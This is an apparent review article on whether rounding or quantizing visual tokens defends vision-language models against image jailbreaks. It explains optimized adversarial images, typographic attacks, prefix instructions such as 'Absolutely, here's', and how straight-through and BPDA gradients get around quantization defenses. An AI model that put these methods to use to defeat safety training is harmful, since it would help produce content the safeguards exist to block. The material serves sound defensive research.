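# Discretizing Model Inputs as a Defense Against Adaptive Attackers

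## How images enter a language model, and what rounding them does

Discretization, also called quantization, replaces a continuous value or vector with the nearest member of a finite set. Engineers use it to compress data and to turn images into sequences of symbols. Some researchers also propose it as a defense for vision-language models, which accept images along with text. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests. An input that gets around the refusal is called a jailbreak, and it can be an image.

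Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, altered a picture of a panda to make MiniGPT-4, an open vision-language model, more likely to produce a set of 66 derogatory sentences. They changed each pixel by at most 16/255 of its range, about 6 percent. They then showed the model the altered picture with 40 harmful instructions, sampled ten answers to each instruction and checked the answers by hand. The model complied with instructions about violence and crime in 50.1 percent of answers with the original picture and 80.0 percent with the altered one, although none of the 66 sentences concerned violence or crime.

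One proposed defense rounds the image's representation on its way into the language model. In *Q-MLLM*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) replace the vector for each small patch of the image with the closest of 16,000 stored vectors. They reason that text has to pass through a fixed list of tokens while images do not, and that attackers exploit this difference by following gradients, the slopes that show how each pixel affects the output. If they are right, giving images a fixed list of their own should make them about as hard to attack as text. The outcome depends on whether rounding removes the harmful images themselves or only the attacker's easiest way of finding them.

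### From pixels to visual tokens

A tokenizer splits a text prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and the language model looks up a stored vector, called an embedding, for each token. Someone typing a prompt can therefore only choose among these stored vectors.

Images usually enter a language model through an adapter. A vision encoder, often one trained to match images with captions, divides the image into square patches and computes a vector for each. A much smaller network, the projector, converts these vectors to the size the language model expects. The resulting visual tokens join the text embeddings in one sequence and pass through the same layers, but a visual token need not match the embedding of any word. It can be any vector that the encoder and projector can produce.

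The encoder in Google's Gemma 3 takes an image of 896 by 896 pixels, computes vectors for 4,096 patches, averages neighboring vectors until 256 remain, and sends those through a linear projection, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes how Alibaba's Qwen3-VL uses a two-layer network to merge each two-by-two block of features into one visual token. Qwen3-VL also injects visual tokens from several layers of the encoder into the corresponding layers of the language model, so rounding only the tokens at the language model's input would leave the injected ones continuous. *Ovis-Embedding* (2026) reports that the later Qwen3.5 still places an encoder's visual tokens in the stream of text tokens. Its developers, however, trained it on mixed text, images and video from the start.

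Other models tokenize images outright. A discrete image tokenizer has an encoder too, but it ends in a codebook, a finite set of vectors, and it passes on only the codebook entry nearest to each encoder output. *Studying Image Tokenizers as Visual Languages in Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) describes this component as the key to models that predict text and image tokens in one sequence. Meta's Chameleon belongs to this family. So does the model of *LongCat-Next* (2026), which represents text, images and audio all as discrete tokens. Q-MLLM sits between the two designs: it is an adapter model with a codebook inserted after the projector. (It has a second codebook, of 128 vectors, which it uses to recognize and reject toxic pictures as a whole.)

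A finite codebook can still be very large. Choosing among 16,000 vectors takes about 14 bits per visual token, while *UniWeTok* (2026) uses a codebook of size $2^{128}$, or 128 bits per token. Ordinary image files are also finite, since they store each color value as one of 256 levels, but this has not prevented attacks. "Continuous" in this debate means "fine-grained enough for gradients to work", and how coarse the rounding is matters more than whether it happens at all.

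There is some disagreement about why images are a weak point, and each explanation gives rounding a different role. Qi and colleagues point to the continuity of image input and to its high dimension. Continuity suggests a search explanation, in which gradients make harmful images easy to find and rounding should help by disrupting those gradients. High dimension suggests a capacity explanation, in which an image gives the attacker more inputs to choose from and rounding helps only as far as it reduces the number of possible images. In MiniGPT-4, a 224-by-224 image takes up 32 tokens, and Qi and colleagues count about $10^{362507}$ possible settings of its pixels, compared with at most $10^{128}$ texts of 32 words from a dictionary of 10,000.

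In *ETA*, Ding, Li and Zhang (2024) also call continuity "the key issue", but for a different reason. The model was safety-trained on text embeddings, and visual tokens lie far from all of them, so its learned refusals may not apply. If this explanation is right, a codebook of visual vectors would not obviously help, because its entries could lie just as far from text embeddings. Nearest-token projection removes this distance by replacing each visual token with the closest embedding in the text vocabulary.

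### Two kinds of harmful image

The altered panda still looks like a panda, but it affects the model through a pattern of small changes that an optimizer found using the model's own gradients. The method has since grown stronger. In *Universal Adversarial Attack on Aligned Multimodal LLMs*, Rahmatullaev, Druzhinina and colleagues (2025) optimized a single synthetic image to make models begin their answers with a phrase such as "Sure, here it is". The image worked across many requests, with success rates of up to 93 percent on certain models.

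Other harmful images need no optimizer. FigStep, a typographic attack, writes the forbidden request into the picture as plain text. MM-SafetyBench, a collection of test cases, includes scenes that an image generator drew from harmful prompts. A person can see at once what is wrong with such pictures, and an attacker can make them without knowing the model's internals. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos et al., 2025) provides useful terms for the contrast between these images and optimized ones. Mismatched generalization, which fits the readable images well, means that safety training never covered a kind of input that the model nonetheless understands. Lack of robustness means that training did cover that kind of input, but too thinly to withstand a deliberate perturbation.

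An optimized pattern may depend on fine differences between vectors, which a quantizer discards, while readable content is much coarser. A model that can still read a street sign after rounding can presumably still read a typographic attack, so a defender who wants to block FigStep by rounding alone must also accept worse reading in general. A defense's high score against readable images is therefore weak evidence of how well it handles optimized ones, and vice versa.

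### What a quantizer does to a gradient

A scalar quantizer rounds each number separately. With a step of 0.25, for instance, it turns 0.40 into 0.50. A vector quantizer rounds a whole vector at once. Given a codebook $e_1, \dots, e_K$, it finds the index of the entry nearest to its input $h$,

$$q(h) = \arg\min_k \lVert h - e_k \rVert,$$

and passes on $e_{q(h)}$ in place of $h$. All the inputs that share a nearest entry form a cell. Loughzali, Vaida and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Expose Path-Dependent Failures in Discrete Medical Image Tokenizers*, define a quantization boundary as a place where the assigned code changes. For a vector quantizer, that is where two codebook entries are equally near. Some tokenizers have no learned codebook and round every coordinate on a fixed scale, and then the boundaries are ordinary rounding thresholds.

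A codebook with two entries shows how this affects an attacker. Let $e_1 = (0, 0)$ and $e_2 = (1, 0)$, and let the encoder produce $h = (0.40, 0.30)$. The squared distances are 0.25 and 0.45, so the quantizer outputs $(0, 0)$. Suppose the attacker wants the output to be $(1, 0)$ and measures failure by the loss $L(z) = (z_1 - 1)^2$, where $z$ is the quantizer's output and $z_1$ its first coordinate. The loss is now 1. Moving $h$ to $(0.41, 0.30)$ leaves the output at $(0, 0)$ and the loss at 1, as does a small change in any other direction. The derivative of the loss with respect to $h$ is therefore zero, both at this point and everywhere else inside the cell.

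When the first coordinate reaches 0.5, the output jumps to $(1, 0)$ and the loss drops to 0. The loss has no derivative at that point because it changes by 1 however small the step across the edge, so the ratio of the change to the step grows without limit as the step shrinks. An attack that relies on the exact gradient starts at 0.40, only 0.1 away, but the slope there is zero, so the attack leaves the input unchanged.

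Attackers usually get around this with a surrogate gradient called the straight-through estimator. The quantizer works as normal in the forward pass, but in the backward pass, which computes slopes, the attacker treats it as if it had copied its input unchanged. In the example, the slope of the loss at the actual output $(0, 0)$ is $2(0 - 1) = -2$ in the first coordinate, and the estimator assigns that slope to $h$. With a step size of 0.02, gradient descent moves the first coordinate from 0.40 to 0.44, then 0.48, then 0.52. The third step crosses the boundary, so the real quantizer now outputs $(1, 0)$. An actual attacker controls pixels rather than $h$, but the encoder between them is a differentiable network, so the attacker can use the chain rule to compute the slope for each pixel from the slope for $h$.

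Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, applied this estimator to defenses that preprocess an image with some function $g$ before classifying it. They reasoned that if $g(x)$ is close to $x$, the derivative of $g$ is close to that of the identity. They then generalized the method as backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker picks any differentiable function that approximates the preprocessing step, runs the true step in the forward pass, and differentiates the approximation in the backward pass. For a vector quantizer, the approximation could be an average of codebook entries weighted toward the nearest ones. The resulting gradients are slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more iterations. When Athalye and colleagues used the approximation in the forward pass too, the attack became many times weaker against one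 defense and useless against another.

Developers face the same zero derivative as attackers when they train a codebook model, and they solve it the same way. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers*, Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026) note that the encoder and codebook of such tokenizers are trained jointly through straight-through updates, and they use the same estimator in their attacks. Zhao and colleagues likewise trained Q-MLLM with a gradient approximation that lets the training signal pass the codebook. One term of their training objective, the commitment loss, penalizes the distance between a vector and the codebook entry that replaces it. This pushes the quantizer's input and output closer together, and the straight-through estimator is accurate when the two nearly agree.

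The surrogate may not work as well for an attacker as it does for a developer. Training needs gradients that are right on average over many images, but an attacker has to steer one image toward one outcome, possibly across many quantization boundaries. With a coarse codebook, the identity function also approximates the quantizer poorly. How well the attack works has to be measured, and it can differ between codebooks.

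### Attackers, budgets and measures

A white-box attacker has the model's architecture and weights, so it can compute gradients. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and read outputs, or prepare an image on another model and hope it also works on the target. Qi and colleagues tried both kinds of attack on LLaVA, another open vision-language model, using text prompts selected to provoke toxic continuations. Without an attack, 9.2 percent of LLaVA's outputs were toxic. Images optimized on MiniGPT-4 raised this to 17.9 percent, and images optimized on LLaVA itself raised it to 52.3 percent.

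An adaptive attacker knows the defense and designs the attack around it. Someone who has every weight of a quantized model but gives up when a standard attack returns zero gradients has made a white-box attack, but not an adaptive one. *Visual Token Compression Enhances Robustness of MLLMs* (2026) tests a defense that discards suspicious visual tokens against an adaptive attacker, who knows the complete rule for discarding and optimizes the image end to end through it. At the larger budgets this attack beat its non-adaptive counterpart, yet it succeeded in at most 32 percent of cases, against up to 66 percent for the undefended model. The result concerns pruning, so it does not directly support rounding, but it shows that a defense can keep part of its effect under an adaptive attack.

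The perturbation budget $\epsilon$ is the largest change the attacker may make to any pixel, as a fraction of the pixel range. Whether the attacker has to keep to a small budget depends on who the attacker is. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr et al., 2023) distinguishes a malicious user, who wants forbidden output and has no need for stealth, from a malicious third party, who plants an input for an honest user's system to process and may have to keep it inconspicuous. A jailbreaker is usually a malicious user and can submit pure noise. A quantizer that withstands attacks at $\epsilon = 8/255$, because changes that small rarely push a vector out of its cell, may still fail against the larger changes this attacker can make.

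Studies of classifiers and question answering usually report robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the model still gets right under attack. Jailbreak studies report the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the output the attacker wants, or the defense success rate, the share of harmful attempts that produce no harmful answer. The unsafe rate is the share of answers that a safety judge marks as unsafe. These figures are hard to compare because the judging methods and baselines differ. Qi and colleagues read answers by hand, Zhao and colleagues used GPT-4o, and Carlini and colleagues checked whether a chosen toxic word appeared anywhere in the output, which also counted a few answers that included the word but then disavowed it. Even with the unmodified panda image, 20 to 50 percent of answers counted as successful attacks, depending on the category.

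### Absent, or merely hard to find

Rounding might eliminate every image within the budget that would make the model comply. It might also leave all those images available and remove only the gradient that led the attacker to them. Researchers call this gradient masking, and it has a long record in defenses for image classifiers. The two-entry codebook above is an example, since every $h$ with a first coordinate over 0.5 still works for the attacker and only the exact gradient is gone. A failed attack doesn't show which of the two happened. Athalye and colleagues observe that a defender has to show that no method can succeed, because one successful method is enough to break a defense.

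The same doubt applies to text, on which the whole proposal is based. Qi and colleagues ran a text version of their attack with 32 freely chosen tokens, as many as an image occupies in MiniGPT-4. It used about twelve times as much computation as the image attack and did worse. On violence and crime, the model complied in only 24.0 percent of answers, less than with the harmless panda image. This might be because few harmful token sequences exist or because the search was poor. Qi and colleagues warn that better discrete optimization could narrow the gap.

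To tell the two apart, Carlini and colleagues used brute force to find prompts that made GPT-2, a small early language model, produce a particular rare token, one with a probability of about one in a million. Each prompt gave them a test that was guaranteed to have a solution. They then ran two leading text attacks of the time, ARCA and GBDA, over the same search space. ARCA solved 11.1 percent of the tests and GBDA solved 3.1 percent. Even when it controlled ten times as many tokens, ARCA failed 69 percent of the tests.

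## Experiments that replace visual tokens with text tokens

### How continuity got the blame

Because of the brute-force tests, Carlini and colleagues were not reassured by the low success rates of text attacks in another of their experiments. They had given the same two attacks 30 tokens with which to make chat models produce toxic phrases. Against Vicuna, a chat model tuned to avoid such output, ARCA succeeded in 6 to 8 percent of cases, depending on the tokens' position in the prompt, and GBDA in at most 1 percent. They then tried to produce the same kind of output with images. Each attack started from random pixels and followed the gradient for up to 500 steps, with no practical limit on how much the pixel values could change. The image attacks succeeded every time on LLaVA, LLaMA Adapter and two versions of MiniGPT-4.

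Carlini and colleagues attribute the difference to weaker search in the text attacks. They conjecture that a better text attack would also work, because image attacks have found input vectors that make the language model misbehave. This is plausible, but it doesn't follow from the image results. The vectors that an image produces need not lie near any sequence of vocabulary embeddings, so text with the same effect may not exist.

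Continuity also cannot explain why the four models differed, since all of them take continuous visual input. Attacks on LLaVA succeeded with a mean distortion of 0.86 (the Euclidean length of the change in pixels), while attacks on the other three needed between 2.51 and 3.91.

In the experiments of Qi and colleagues, text and image attacks performed more similarly on disinformation and toxicity than on violence. Their 32-token text attack produced disinformation in 68.9 percent of answers, compared with 58.9 percent for the image with pixel changes of up to 16/255. On RealToxicityPrompts, a set of prompts that invite toxic continuations, 54.8 percent of outputs were toxic with the adversarial text and 53.6 percent with that image, up from 34.8 percent with the harmless panda image. Images did clearly better than text on these measures only when larger changes were allowed, reaching 91.1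 percent for disinformation and 66.0 percent for toxicity with no limit. This fits the capacity explanation at least as well as the search explanation, because the attacker has the gradient whatever the limit on pixel changes, but a looser limit gives them more images to choose from.

Qi and colleagues also weakened their images' effect with DiffPure, which adds random noise to an image and then uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to reconstruct a clean version. DiffPure reduced the toxic share for the unrestricted image from 66.0 percent to between 31.0 and 33.8 percent, about the level of the harmless panda, while keeping the visual tokens continuous. A rounding defense that stops an image optimized against the undefended model may likewise only be erasing a fine pattern that the attacker never designed to survive processing. Qi and colleagues warn that adaptive attacks might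 get past DiffPure.

### What each explanation predicts

Ding and colleagues shifted the argument from optimized images to ordinary harmful ones, and the three explanations imply different effects of discretization on ordinary harmful images.

If rounding works by making the attacker's search harder, it should hinder only attackers who search, and it should hinder them less as they find better surrogates or better discrete search methods. Someone who pairs an ordinary photograph with a harmful question does no searching, so rounding should leave the answers about as unsafe as before.

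If the capacity explanation is right, nearest-token projection may not restrict attackers enough. LLaVA-1.5 turns an image into 576 visual tokens, and its language model has a vocabulary of 32,000, so the projection leaves at most $32{,}000^{576}$ sequences, or about $10^{2595}$. An attacker probably can't reach all of them from pixels, but this limit is far higher than the $10^{128}$ short texts with which Qi and colleagues compared their images. A defender would therefore have to reduce the number of visual tokens as well as project them. Ordinary pictures should again be unaffected.

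Only the distribution explanation implies that nearest-token projection makes ordinary pictures safer. If that explanation is right, moving the visual tokens closer to text tokens without rounding them should also help, because safety would depend on that distance rather than on restricting the tokens to a finite set. An experiment on ordinary pictures can therefore support the distribution explanation, but it provides little evidence about search or capacity.

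### The mapping experiment

Ding and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind. They applied nearest-token projection, counting as nearest the text embedding with the highest cosine similarity. (Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths.) They tested four open models on SPA-VL Harm, which has 265 pairs of pictures and harmful questions, and on 100 random items from VLSafe, another safety dataset. MD-Judge-v0.2-internlm2_7B, a language model fine-tuned to recognize unsafe answers, did the marking. These are the unsafe rates in percent:

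| Model | SPA-VL Harm, original tokens | SPA-VL Harm, mapped tokens | VLSafe, original tokens | VLSafe, mapped tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 46.04 | 39.25 | 78.00 | 40.00 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 40.75 | 24.91 | 61.00 | 41.00 |
| InternVL-Chat-1.0-7B | 46.79 | 35.09 | 77.00 | 47.00 |
| InternLM-XComposer-2.5-7B | 27.55 | 21.51 | 15.00 | 7.00 |

The rate of unsafe answers fell in all eight comparisons. Ding and colleagues describe the drop from 46.04 to 39.25 percent as a 7 percent reduction, but it is 6.8 percentage points, or 15 percent of the original rate. That is 18 fewer unsafe answers out of 265. Treating the two runs as independent samples gives a standard error of about 4 points, so this drop alone could be chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for all eight drops together, and those on VLSafe are larger, up to 38 points.

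Three of the four models still gave unsafe answers to at least 40 percent of the VLSafe items, even though every vector they received now came from the text vocabulary. Ding and colleagues' table therefore shows at most that something about continuous visual tokens contributes to the safety failures, though they conclude that these tokens are the primary cause.

The experiment also does not test optimized attacks. Nobody designed these pictures to survive the mapping, whereas an adaptive attacker would choose pixels based on the words they map to.

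The mapping turned a picture of knives into a long run of "weapons" mixed with fragments such as "few" and "ass". A picture of a man dressed as Batman became many repetitions of "Bat" and "Trump", with scraps of Russian. When asked how to detonate a bomb in a city, the model gave advice if it received the original tokens for the knives and refused if it received the mapped ones. Ding and colleagues take such cases to mean that the mapping turns offensive images into harmful words, which the language model's existing safety training can handle. But the question was openly harmful by itself, so the model may have refused because the picture no longer interfered with the question, regardless of how it interpreted "weapons".

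A variant of the experiment adds to this doubt. When Ding and colleagues chose the nearest embedding by Euclidean distance instead, the words matched the pictures less closely, yet the unsafe rate on SPA-VL Harm fell by 8 percent rather than 7. That difference is too small to mean anything, but words that fit the pictures better did not visibly improve safety.

### Restored refusals or lost content

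Three controls would help show why the rate fell: replacing the visual tokens with random vocabulary entries, removing the image, and measuring how well the model still answers harmless questions about its pictures after the mapping. If random entries lowered the rate just as much, the meaning of the mapped words would be irrelevant. Ding and colleagues report none of these controls for the mapping. They did test ordinary question answering for their main defense, which works differently. They also found that visual fine-tuning raises the unsafe rate on SPA-VL Harm even when the model gets no image, but they don't compare that result with the mapping.

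Evidence from other groups makes lost content a serious possibility. In *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) added noise to pictures that accompany the harmful prompts of HADES, a jailbreak benchmark, in four steps ending in pure noise. LLaVA-1.5-7B complied less often as the noise hid more of the picture. In *Why Does Weak-OOD Help?*, Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2025) cut pictures into blocks and shuffled them, which mostly made attacks on the standard versions of LLaVA-1.5 less successful. Neither group discretized anything, so degrading a picture can evidently make a model of this kind safer without bringing its visual tokens any closer to text.

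Wei and colleagues report, however, that adding a blank image to the HADES prompts raised the success rate of jailbreaks on LLaVA-1.5-7B by 28.13 percent over text alone. A blank image has no harmful content for a mapping to destroy, so this result favors the distribution explanation, or at least some effect of having visual tokens in the input.

Zhou and colleagues offer a formula that helps to separate the possibilities. Let $I$ be the probability that the model grasps enough of the harmful intent, $r$ the probability that it then refuses, and $q$ the probability that an answer without a refusal really delivers what the attacker wanted. The probability that an attack succeeds is

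$$A = I\,(1 - r)\,q.$$

Ding and colleagues explain the fall in $A$ by a rise in $r$. Garbling the picture could also lower $I$, if the picture carries part of the request, or $q$, if the model needs the picture to say anything specific. The mapped models refuse outright in the paper's printed examples, which points to $r$, but these are a few selected cases. Counting refusals across all 265 items would show how much of the drop came from $r$.

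Captioning is a more natural way to turn an image into text, and Ding and colleagues tested a defense that uses it, called ECSO. The model checks its own first answer and, if it finds the answer unsafe, captions the image and answers again with the caption in place of the image. This cut the unsafe rate of LLaVA-1.5-7B on SPA-VL Harm from 46.04 to 23.40 percent, a much larger reduction than the mapping achieved. ECSO has the advantage of redoing only the answers it has flagged, but the gap still suggests that readable prose triggers a model's refusals better than a string of nearest tokens does.

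Captions gave almost no protection when the attacker also used the text. Ding and colleagues combined an adversarial image made by Qi and colleagues with an instruction to begin the answer with "Absolutely, here's". LLaVA-1.5-7B gave unsafe answers in 97.5 percent of cases without a defense and 95.0 percent with ECSO. ECSO's check must have caught most of the unsafe answers, because the rate dropped to 25.0 percent when Ding and colleagues kept the check but replaced the captioning with their own method of correcting answers. The instruction alone, added to harmful text prompts with no image, raised the model's unsafe rate from 10.77 to 98.85 percent, so changing the visual tokens cannot stop this attack.

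### Moving visual tokens closer to text without rounding

The mapping makes the tokens discrete and also moves them into the region that text occupies. In *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap*, Yang, Stice and colleagues (2025) moved the tokens closer to text without making them discrete. They found that visual tokens in one version of LLaVA-1.5 were more than 30 times as far from text embeddings as text embeddings were from each other. Across a handful of open models, they also found that those with a larger gap between image and text representations gave more unsafe answers on HADES, with a correlation of 0.71. This evidence is weak because it comes from so few models, but they then altered the gap directly.

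Developers of adapter models usually begin by training the projector on captioned images while the language model stays frozen. Yang and colleagues added a penalty at this stage. For an image with visual tokens $v_1, \dots, v_m$ and a caption with text embeddings $t_1, \dots, t_n$, the projector minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{caption}} + \alpha \, \frac{1}{mn} \sum_{a=1}^{m} \sum_{b=1}^{n} \lVert v_a - t_b \rVert^2 ,$$

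where the first term measures how badly the model predicts the caption, and $\alpha$ keeps the penalty at about the same size as that term. The method, ReGap, uses no safety data. It lowered LLaVA-1.5's unsafe rate by up to 16.3 percent on several safety tests, and the model's general abilities held up. The visual tokens were as continuous as before, so distance from text can matter without continuity being the cause.

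But pulling representations toward text does not reliably help. Wei and colleagues tested CMRM, which does this inside the language model while it runs. On HADES prompts with generated pictures, it reduced the rate of successful jailbreaks of LLaVA-1.5-7B only from 77.3 to 73.8 percent. The rate fell much further on MM-SafetyBench, from 80.6 to 49.2 percent, but rose on RedTeam2K, from 39.3 to 46.2 percent. CMRM also lowered the model's score on MM-Vet, a test of general visual ability, from 32.1 to 15.3. Nearest-token projection moves visual tokens toward text more crudely than CMRM moves hidden representations, so the mapping experiment's lack of a usefulness measure is a serious gap.

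### Rival accounts of the safety gap

Wei and colleagues believe that movement in one particular direction matters, rather than distance from text in general. They measured the shift an image causes as the difference between the model's internal representations at the prompt's last token with and without the image. They then averaged the representations of 50 harmful prompts that the model had answered and, separately, of 50 that it had refused. They defined the "jailbreak direction" as the direction from the refused average to the answered one. Images moved the representation further in this direction in successful jailbreaks than in refused prompts, and hardly moved it in this direction for harmless inputs.

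Some of that result is expected, since the direction was derived from the same distinction it is then used to separate. The interventions are stronger evidence. Shifting refused prompts along the direction turned 67.7 to 80.1 percent of them into jailbreaks. Subtracting the image's shift along it cut the HADES figure from 77.3 to 12.2 percent, compared with 73.8 percent for CMRM, and barely changed the model's scores on ordinary tests. Nearest-token projection might also reduce this shift, but only incidentally, because it picks tokens for their closeness to the image vectors and not for their effect on refusal.

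Wei and colleagues also think that the model recognizes the harm and merely fails to refuse. They point out that the answers in successful jailbreaks often contain warnings about safety or the law. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue nearly the opposite in *Risk Awareness Injection*. They think the harmful meaning reaches the model too faintly to trigger a refusal, a problem they call risk signal dilution. They collected the embeddings of unsafe words and measured how closely the visual tokens in Qwen2-VL aligned with them at each layer. Alignment was lower in successful jailbreaks than in refused attacks, slightly in the early layers and much lower in the final ones.

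Differences in test data may explain the disagreement. Wei and colleagues used prompts whose text was openly harmful, while Wang and colleagues used FigStep and MM-SafetyBench, where much of the harm can be in the image. If dilution is the problem, the mapping should help when it makes an unsafe concept more explicit, such as by turning knives into "weapons", and it should backfire when the nearest word to a threatening image is innocent.

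Wang and colleagues' own defense adds unsafe-word embeddings to the few visual tokens that already resemble them, and leaves those tokens continuous. They report large reductions in attack success. But in their results for DeepSeek-VL, the attack success rate with the defense is 15.3 percent of the rate without it in many categories, including hate speech and pornography. Separate measurements are unlikely to produce the same ratio so consistently, so these results need to be replicated before they can be relied on.

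Visual fine-tuning may weaken a model's safety training before the model is given any image. It changes the language model's weights, and Ding and colleagues mention the suggestion that unsafe material in the fine-tuning data makes the model forget its safety training. Their no-image result fits this. If the model no longer refuses harmful requests in plain text, converting images to text can't restore those refusals. But fine-tuning can't be the whole cause, because the images of Qi and colleagues jailbroke both MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP, which keep their language model frozen. Without an image, these two models behave exactly like the text-only Vicuna inside them.

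Zhou and colleagues' findings suggest that the mapping could make some models less safe, because mild distortion weakened refusals sooner than it weakened understanding. When they shuffled pictures in four blocks, GPT-4o-mini's refusal rate fell from 84.11 to 73.52 percent, but its accuracy at labeling the inputs as harmful barely changed, from 38.80 to 37.64 percent. With GPT-5, refusals fell from 97.74 to 91.10 percent. They suggest this happens because models see a huge variety of images in general training and a much narrower range in safety training, but they stress that they haven't demonstrated this mechanism.

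The effect can only appear in a model that would otherwise refuse. In a version of LLaVA with extra safety training, no attack succeeded with intact pictures, but some succeeded after mild shuffling. Replacing visual tokens with their nearest text tokens also distorts the input. Every vector in the resulting sequence belongs to the vocabulary, but safety training probably included few texts that read like "weapons" repeated a dozen times among stray syllables. Most of the models in the mapping experiment already complied often, so the experiment can't show how the mapping would affect a model that normally refuses.

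*GuardAlign* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) repeats the claim about continuity, citing Ding and colleagues, but does not test it. Its defense keeps the visual tokens continuous while masking suspicious parts of the image and strengthening the model's attention to a safety reminder. With this defense, LLaVA-1.5-7B gave unsafe answers to 10.31 percent of SPA-VL Harm, compared with 39.25 percent with the mapping. Llama 3.2 Vision, whose safety training covered both images and text, gave unsafe answers to 7.17 percent with no added defense.

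## What rounding can and cannot guarantee mathematically

The mapping experiment leaves open whether rounding removes adversarial images or only makes them hard to find with gradients. In at least one case, it provably removes them. The model's output on an input $x$ is $f(q(x))$, where $q$ is the quantizer and $f$ is everything after it. If every input within the attacker's budget of $x$ lies in the same cell as $x$, then $q$ returns the same value for all of them, so no attack within that budget can change the output, however fragile $f$ is.

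This guarantee does not depend on gradient masking, but it only covers changes to a given starting image. A jailbreaker can submit any image, so they only need some sequence of codes that makes the model comply. The condition is also stricter than necessary, because a code can change without changing the model's answer.

### Grey levels and a budget of 8/255

If the 0 to 255 range of a grey pixel is divided into 16 equal cells, each cell is about 15.9 units wide, so no point in it is more than about 7.97 units from the nearer edge. A budget of 8/255 allows a move of 8 units, which is enough to push every pixel value out of its cell except 0 to 7 and 248 to 255. Those values are safe because they lie in the two end cells, which can be left from only one side, and they are more than 8 units from that boundary.

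The usual rounding formula places the 16 levels at 0, 17, 34 and so on up to 255, which makes the inner cells 17 units wide. A pixel exactly on a level is 8.5 units from the nearest boundary, so a change of up to 8 units can't make it round to a different level. Such a change can alter the result for every other pixel value. For example, a pixel at 16 normally rounds to 17, but it rounds to 0 if an attacker lowers it to 8. Only 16 of the 256 possible values are therefore safe.

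With only two levels, black and white, the boundary is at 127.5, and the attacker can flip only pixels with values between 120 and 135. If pixel values are evenly spread, that is about 6.3 percent of them. But each flip changes the pixel by 255 units instead of 17.

Coarser rounding therefore makes flips rarer and larger, and for evenly spread pixels the two effects cancel exactly. Suppose the attacker wants to raise a pixel by up to $\epsilon$ and the quantizer has a step of $w$, with $w$ at least as large as $\epsilon$. The pixel has to lie within $\epsilon$ below a boundary, which happens with probability $\epsilon / w$, and it then jumps by $w$. The average gain is

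$$\frac{\epsilon}{w} \cdot w = \epsilon,$$

the same as without any rounding. Against a linear classifier, which just adds up weighted pixel values, rounding such pixels gives the defender nothing on average, whatever the number of levels. Deep networks are not linear and may react differently to a few large changes than to many small ones. Still, the calculation suggests that a dependable benefit has to come from pixels that lie far from the boundaries more often than an even spread would put them there.

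Nearly every pixel in MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, is either ink or background. With a threshold of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, an attacker with a very large budget of 0.3 can flip only pixels between 0.2 and 0.8, and few pixels fall in that range.

### Why separated data matters

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018) built a theory around this property in *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*. They asked whether a codebook fitted to the data would do better than simple pixel rounding, which adaptive attacks had already broken on complex images. Such a codebook must meet two conflicting requirements. Its entries, called codewords, must be far enough apart that small changes don't move a pixel from one to another, and they must represent the images well enough for a classifier to stay accurate.

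Their main algorithm takes the most common pixel value in the training images as the first codeword, deletes all pixels within a distance $r$ of it, and repeats until it has $k$ codewords. Their proof rests on idealized assumptions. It assumes that every clean image begins as a skeleton in which each pixel equals one of $k$ true codewords, which are equally common and at least $\Gamma$ apart. Noise then moves each pixel by at most $\Gamma/8$, with small moves more likely than large ones. Under these assumptions, they prove that the algorithm, given enough training pixels, finds every true codeword to within an error $\nu$, which has to be smaller than $\Gamma/16$.

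If an attacker now moves each pixel by up to $5\nu$, each pixel ends up less than $\Gamma/8 + 5\Gamma/16 = 7\Gamma/16$ from its true codeword, and so less than $\Gamma/2$ from the corresponding learned codeword. Every other learned codeword is more than $\Gamma/2$ away, so the pixel still rounds correctly. The classifier then has to tolerate only the error of $\nu$ in the learned codewords rather than an attack of size $5\nu$.

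Real images may not satisfy these assumptions, so Chen and colleagues also attacked classifiers with and without the codebook. They used BPDA, replacing the rounding step with a distance-weighted average of codewords in the backward pass. They did not retrain the classifiers on rounded images. All accuracies below are percentages.

| Dataset (codewords) | Training | Budget | Accuracy, original pixels | Accuracy, rounded | Robust accuracy, original pixels | Robust accuracy, rounded |
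|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (2) | normal | 0.3 | 99.17 | 98.81 | 0.00 | 75.35 |
| MNIST (2) | adversarial | 0.3 | 98.40 | 98.17 | 92.72 | 97.24 |
| Fashion-MNIST (2) | normal | 0.1 | 91.18 | 77.18 | 0.00 | 38.07 |
| Fashion-MNIST (2) | adversarial | 0.1 | 86.26 | 82.68 | 71.53 | 66.52 |
| CIFAR-10 (300) | normal | 2/255 | 95.01 | 91.30 | 4.20 | 7.60 |
| CIFAR-10 (300) | adversarial | 8/255 | 87.25 | 87.30 | 45.50 | 46.90 |
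| Traffic signs (300) | normal | 8/255 | 97.35 | 96.80 | 7.83 | 16.22 |
| Traffic signs (300) | adversarial | 8/255 | 94.11 | 93.96 | 74.34 | 75.31 |
| ImageNet (300) | normal | 1/255 | 94.50 | 89.30 | 27.50 | 34.80 |

Rounding made the normally trained MNIST classifier much more robust but did little for color photographs. On CIFAR-10 and the traffic signs, nearly all the robustness came from adversarial training. Even on Fashion-MNIST, whose small grey pictures of clothes have the same format as MNIST, rounding to two codewords lowered ordinary accuracy by 14 points and made the adversarially trained classifier less robust. K-medoids, a different clustering method, did better on Fashion-MNIST but about the same elsewhere.

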